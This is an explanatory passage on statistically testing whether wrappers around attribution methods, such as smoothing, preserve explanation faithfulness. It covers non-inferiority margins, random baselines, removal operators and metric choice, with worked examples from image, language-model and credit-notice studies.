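Step 4 matters because removing more of an input usually changes the output more. If a wrapper keeps 12% of the pixels in an image, it should be compared with the top 12% of the base map for that image. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests a modified version of Grad-CAM this way, removing the 5% of pixels ranked highest by each explainer. A wrapper that sets many scores to zero also needs a rule for ties. If the computer breaks ties by pixel position, it will remove a compact block from the top of the image, which may affect the model more than removing scattered pixels would.

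Some wrappers simply keep the highest-scoring features of the base map. A matched comparison between such a wrapper and its base map always shows a difference of zero, because it removes the same features for both. It is more useful to ask whether the selected features alone preserve the prediction and how many are needed to do so.

The random explainer in step 6 shows how much of a gain comes from the wrapper's effect on the shape of the map. Suppose smoothing lowers the deletion area from 0.35 to 0.33 for a gradient map and from 0.51 to 0.49 for random maps. Random maps contain no information about the model and improved by the same amount, so the gradient map's improvement is not evidence that smoothing recovered such information.

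Pairing in step 7 makes the test much more precise, because deletion areas vary more between images than between two explanations of the same image. Suppose that across 200 images, the areas have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the differences within images have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.0035 with pairing, and 0.020 if the analyst treats the two explanations as separate samples. The inputs must also be independent, so if one patient contributes several scans, the analyst should average that patient's differences first.

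### Why "no significant difference" does not show preservation

An ordinary test checks whether the average difference could be zero. A non-significant result can mean that the difference is small or that the test had too few inputs to detect a large one, so an analyst could get "no significant difference" by testing fewer images.

A non-inferiority test, which is common in drug trials, reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the wrapper makes explanations worse by at least the margin. For deletion area, where higher is worse, it computes a one-sided 95% upper limit on the average rise:

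upper limit = mean rise + t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of images, and t is about 1.65 for 200 images and 1.68 for 50. The test shows preservation if the upper limit is below the margin.

Suppose the mean rise is 0.004, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the margin is 0.01:

| Images | p-value for "no difference" | Upper limit | Preservation shown? |
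|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.0159 | No |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.0098 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0058 | Yes |

The difference is not significant with 50 or 200 images, but only the larger sample rules out a loss of 0.01. With 2,000 images, the wrapped explanations are significantly worse, but the test still shows preservation because the loss is smaller than the margin.

Before the test, researchers should calculate how many images it needs. If the wrapper truly causes no loss, about 155 images give an 80% chance of showing preservation at this margin. If the true rise is 0.004, the same chance requires about 430 images. With 200 images, a wrapper with that rise would pass only about half the time.

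Williamson and colleagues say that CASE maintains "competitive fidelity". They compare it with each of the other explainers using a paired t-test on the drop in the model's confidence. This test can show that one explainer causes a larger drop than another, but a non-significant result would not show that the two are equally faithful. The researchers could run a non-inferiority test on the same per-image differences if they chose a margin.

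### Inputs made worse, and computing cost

A wrapper can pass this test and still make many individual explanations worse. If the differences in the example follow a normal distribution, the explanation gets worse for 53% of images, by more than the margin for 45%, and by more than 0.05 for 18%.

A claim that a wrapper preserves faithfulness on nearly every input requires counting the inputs where it fails. If faithfulness drops by more than the margin on none of 200 images, the true share of images with such a drop is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. If the wrapper uses random noise, some apparent failures will be due to chance in a single run, which is another reason to average over runs.

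It is best to report the number of model calls as well as the running time. In the benchmark from Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad averaged 20.9 milliseconds per image and the plain gradient averaged 31.9, even though SmoothGrad computes the gradient on several noisy copies of each image. So the timings must reflect something besides the amount of computation, such as how the software groups the copies.

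### Choosing a margin

Whether a margin of 0.01 is small depends on the test. One way to judge it is to compare it with the gap between the base explanation's score and a random ranking's score. If the margin is a tenth of that gap, a wrapped explanation that stays within it keeps at least nine-tenths of the base explanation's advantage over chance.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much this gap can vary. They tested seven explainers on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 116 test samples and removed patches in steps of 5%, with four removal operators. Two operators replaced patches with a black or white value outside the range found in the scans, and a third used the lowest intensity in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the transformer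 from using a patch.

| Removal operator | Deletion area, random ranking | Deletion area, Grad-CAM | Gap | Margin of 0.01 as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 | 125% |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 | 13% |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 | 7% |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 | 6% |

With attention masking, a wrapper that passed with a margin of 0.01 would keep most of Grad-CAM's advantage over random scores. With black patches, a wrapper that replaced Grad-CAM's scores with random numbers would raise the area by only 0.008. This is within the margin, so with enough scans it would pass the faithfulness test.

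The uninformative reference also needs to be chosen carefully, because it can make the margin too wide. On the lender's model, Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 0.0067 and an all-zero explanation has an infidelity of 0.60, so a margin of a tenth of the gap is 0.059. Giving every applicant the scores (0.5, 0.5) raises infidelity by only 0.027, so this useless explanation would pass. If these constant scores are the reference instead, the margin shrinks to 0.0027 and they fail.

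The margin can also be based on a loss of faithfulness that users already accept. If a lender halves the number of LIME samples to save time, and this raises the deletion area by 0.006, the lender could hardly object to a wrapper that raises it by no more than that. The test results are a poor basis for the margin, because an analyst who has seen them can always find a margin that the wrapper meets.

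Losses can also add up when several wrappers are applied in sequence. Five wrappers could each raise the deletion area by 0.008, within a margin of 0.01, and together raise it by 0.04. A test should therefore compare the final explanation with the original, not with the version before the last wrapper.

### How the removal operator changes the verdict

In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM had the lowest deletion area when patches were replaced with white or with the lowest intensity. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, was slightly lower with black patches (0.346 against 0.347), and the two tied at 0.336 with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues give a confidence interval for each method but none for the paired differences, so these small changes in order may be due to chance.

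The change in the gap between HiResCAM and a random ranking is much clearer. HiResCAM's area was 0.095 below that of a random ranking with attention masking, but 0.003 above it with black patches. Poolpol and colleagues write that explainers do about as well as random masking when patches are replaced with a fixed intensity. Their figures support this for black patches but not for white ones, where Grad-CAM did clearly better than random masking.

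They also averaged each method's maps over the three output classes, using absolute gradients, to compare them fairly with attention maps that are the same for every class. Under attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, removing about four-fifths of its advantage over a random ranking. The area for Grad-SAM, which uses class gradients to weight the transformer's attention maps, improved slightly, from 0.412 to 0.403. A wrapper's effect on one base explainer may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another.

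Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compare three removal operators on nine datasets of images, sounds and brain-wave recordings (EEG). Their own operator, Adversarial Information Masking, replaces each removed feature with its value from an altered copy of the input. The alterations are small, but they are computed to raise the model's error and are strong enough that the model does no better than chance on the full copy. Of the other two operators, one sets removed features to zero and the other interpolates them from their surroundings, as ROAD does.

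They replaced the highest-ranked features first, then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked. The score is the average difference in accuracy between the two orders, divided by the loss of accuracy when every feature is replaced. A good ranking gets a high score and a random one should get zero. The table shows average scores on sound spectrograms.

| Explanation | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
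|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with signs | 0.003 | 0.657 | 0.267 |
| SmoothGrad, absolute values | 0.431 | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| Random ranking | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |

The signed gradient scored best under interpolation but was barely distinguishable from a random ranking under adversarial replacement. For all six feature types tested, the best method under adversarial replacement was different from the best method under either of the other two operators.

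A linear model shows one reason operators can disagree. Suppose the slopes are 0.5 and 0.3, and the feature values are 0.2 and 1. Setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 0.1 and 0.3, so the second feature matters more. Moving each feature by 0.1 in the harmful direction lowers the output by 0.05 and 0.03, so the first matters more. The effect of zeroing depends on slope times value, which is what Integrated Gradients computes here, while the effect of the adversarial step depends only on the size of the slope.

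The results partly fit this pattern. In three of the five sound and EEG settings, zeroing selected a version of Integrated Gradients, and the adversarial operator selected a method based on unsigned gradients. The adversarial operator may favour gradient-like explanations because of how it chooses its replacements.

It did well on a basic check. Random rankings scored within 0.003 of zero in every setting, compared with averages of up to 0.088 when using interpolation and 0.126 when using zeros. By the paper's count, it also ranked explainers most consistently between the two removal orders in 30 of 48 configurations. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistent rankings can still be biased.

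Their image results allow a comparison between explainers with and without noise averaging:

| Explainer | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient → SmoothGrad | 0.362 → 0.404 | 0.426 → 0.458 | 0.314 → 0.348 |
| Grad-CAM++ → Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.531 → 0.538 | 0.567 → 0.581 | 0.531 → 0.536 |

Averaging helped under all three operators, although the best explainer differed between operators. On sounds and EEG, SmoothGrad changed the signed gradient's score by at most 0.017. These results are averages over datasets and models without paired differences, so we can't tell from them how reliable the gains are. The results also conflict with the benchmark from Nishankar and colleagues, where SmoothGrad scored lower than the gradient on six of eight networks by a different metric.

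Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use an image generator to fill the regions an explanation scores highest with content from the model's second-choice class. The explanation scores well if the prediction changes to that class. Older tests that delete, blur or average pixels all ranked SmoothGrad first on convolutional networks, while the new test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. They also often failed to separate real explanation maps from random ones.

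Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels disrupt the network without removing the relevant evidence. But their test may put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, because it reduces each map to coarse patches before filling them in. The test also weights each success by how closely the explainer's map after the change matches its map before. An explainer that always highlighted the same region would get the full weight.

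They support the new test by showing that its rankings agree better with human preferences, but this is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

### Beating random selections of the same size

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, propose a test for language models that compares an explanation with random selections of the same size. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the 20% of words (strictly, tokens) that the explanation ranks highest, and delete or replace the rest.
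2. Measure how much of the model's score survives, on a scale where 1 is the original score and 0 is the score for an empty input.
3. Repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size.
4. Report the win rate, which is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, together with an effect size and a p-value.

In their example, a model is 78% confident that a film review is positive. It is 72% confident when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 50% confident with no words. The selection therefore retains (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the score. If the selection beats 46 of 50 random selections, its win rate is 92%.

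The paper calls this strong faithfulness, but the p-value is (1 + 4)/51, or 0.098, which is not significant at the 5% level. With 50 random selections, an explanation has to beat at least 49 of them to be significant on a single text.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. One operator deletes the unselected words, and the other replaces them with passages from other texts. The table gives average win rates for explanations based on attention weights.

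| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2, changing the operator reduced a strong result on logical inference to below chance but raised the win rate on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results with both operators and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

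The number of words kept can also reverse a comparison. On German text with GPT-2, gradients had a win rate of 54.5% and attention 47.2% when the top 10% of words were kept. When the top 50% were kept, gradients had 42.0% and attention 66.6%. A test of a wrapper should therefore use several matched sizes, chosen in advance.

Random baselines can reveal explanations that are worse than chance. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explainer had a win rate below 50%. But many of these were close to 50%, and only two were below 40%, the cutoff for "anti-faithful" in the paper's figure. Without a statistical test for each combination, it is unclear how many are actually worse than chance.

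A high win rate for a wrapped explanation does not show that the wrapper preserved faithfulness. Suppose the base selection retains 95% of the score, the wrapped one retains 60%, and no random selection retains more than 50%. Both then have a win rate of 100%, even though the wrapper lost more than a third of what the base selection retained. The test in step 7 should use the retained score itself, with random selections only as a reference. Scoring 50 random selections also takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score.

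### A metric that cannot tell explainers apart

A metric can fail to show a difference because it measures almost nothing. Nishankar and colleagues used faithfulness correlation, which replaces random groups of pixels and correlates the resulting drops in output with the sums of those pixels' attribution scores. Average values on their eight networks ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a test across the networks found no significant difference between the explainers (p = 0.57). They interpret this as a "genuine null" rather than a lack of statistical power.

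A p-value of 0.57 does not show that the explainers are equally faithful, just as the test with 50 images could not show preservation. A simpler explanation is that the metric was too noisy at these settings. Each correlation used only 20 groups of 224 pixels, and each group covered less than half a percent of the image. With 20 measurements, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.23. The reported values had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across images, about what chance alone would produce.

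Averaging over images can recover a weak signal. If the 1,000 images are independent, most averages would fall within about 0.015 of zero by chance alone. Many of the reported averages fall outside that range, so some differences on individual networks may be real, even though they don't produce a consistent ranking. Before using this metric to test a wrapper, an analyst should check that it can distinguish the base explainer from a random ranking. If it can't, a random ranking could also pass the test of preserving the score.

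### Justifying a metric by the use of the explanation

Even metrics that work well can give conflicting results, and more data will not settle which one to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is because an attribution alone does not specify what is being claimed about the model. A list of selected features could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that they are enough to support it. A set of scores could be a prediction of how the output will change, or only a ranking of the features.

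To compare metrics, they break each one down into three choices: which altered inputs to examine, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They describe eight existing metrics in this way and sort them into three groups:

- Correspondence metrics, such as infidelity, check whether the scores predict changes in the output.
- Dependence metrics, such as comprehensiveness, check whether disturbing the selected features lowers the output.
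- Retained-support metrics, such as sufficiency and insertion, check whether the selected features keep the output high.

They conclude that these metrics share a general idea of faithfulness but specify its details differently. Someone choosing between them has to justify those details by the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose.

Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley contributions, measured against an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input.

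Interactions between factors are harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and high credit utilization raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 each to history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

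The choice of metric determines which notice looks most faithful:

| Two reasons given | Fall in risk score if both are corrected | Risk score if only these two remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and delinquency | 7 | 3 |
| Short history and utilization | 4 | 4 |

The pair short history and delinquency scores better on comprehensiveness, while the pair delinquency and inquiries scores better on sufficiency. A wrapper that replaced inquiries with short history in the notice would therefore make it more faithful by the first metric and less faithful by the second.

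Comprehensiveness seems closer to the purpose of helping applicants find errors and improve their records, but Shanklin and colleagues do not claim that this purpose provides a complete rule. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so a test that corrects one factor at a time would identify neither as a reason. The notice lists reasons without numbers, so a wrapper that rescales the scores but keeps their order causes no harm here, however much it raises infidelity.

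One objection is that a provider could pick whichever use justifies the metric its wrapper passes. Fixing the metric and its justification before the test makes this harder, as does publishing them. Some choices are also poor for any use. For example, replacing breast tissue with an impossible black value made most explainers look no better than random, which reflects a faulty measurement rather than a different view of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether disagreements over the replacement value come from faulty measurement or from different views of faithfulness, and the answer probably depends on the case.

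### Combining several metrics

Passing several metrics is stronger evidence that a wrapper preserved faithfulness if the metrics come from different groups and use different removal operators. Passing both sufficiency and insertion adds less, because both measure whether the selected features keep the output high. Metrics can also agree because they share a fault. For example, several metrics that black out pixels may all give good scores to maps whose blacked-out pixels disrupt the network.

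Whether the tests need a correction for multiple testing depends on the claim. If the claim is that the wrapper preserved faithfulness on all of five metrics, each test can use the 5% level without a correction, because every test must succeed to support the claim. This requirement lowers power. If each test has an 80% chance of success and the tests are independent, all five succeed only 33% of the time. If success on any one metric is enough, the analysis needs a correction, because the chance of a false claim rises to as much as 23% with five independent tests.

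No number of metrics can show that the wrapped explanation is faithful if the base explanation was not. The results also apply only to the model, base explainer, inputs and perturbations tested. The same limit applies to weights optimized for a single metric.

A precise claim therefore includes these details. For the worked example, it might read: "When we replaced removed pixels with a blur, smoothing this network's gradient maps raised the deletion area by an average of 0.004 on 200 images. The 95% upper limit was 0.0098, below the limit of 0.01 we set in advance. The area rose by more than 0.01 on 45% of the images."
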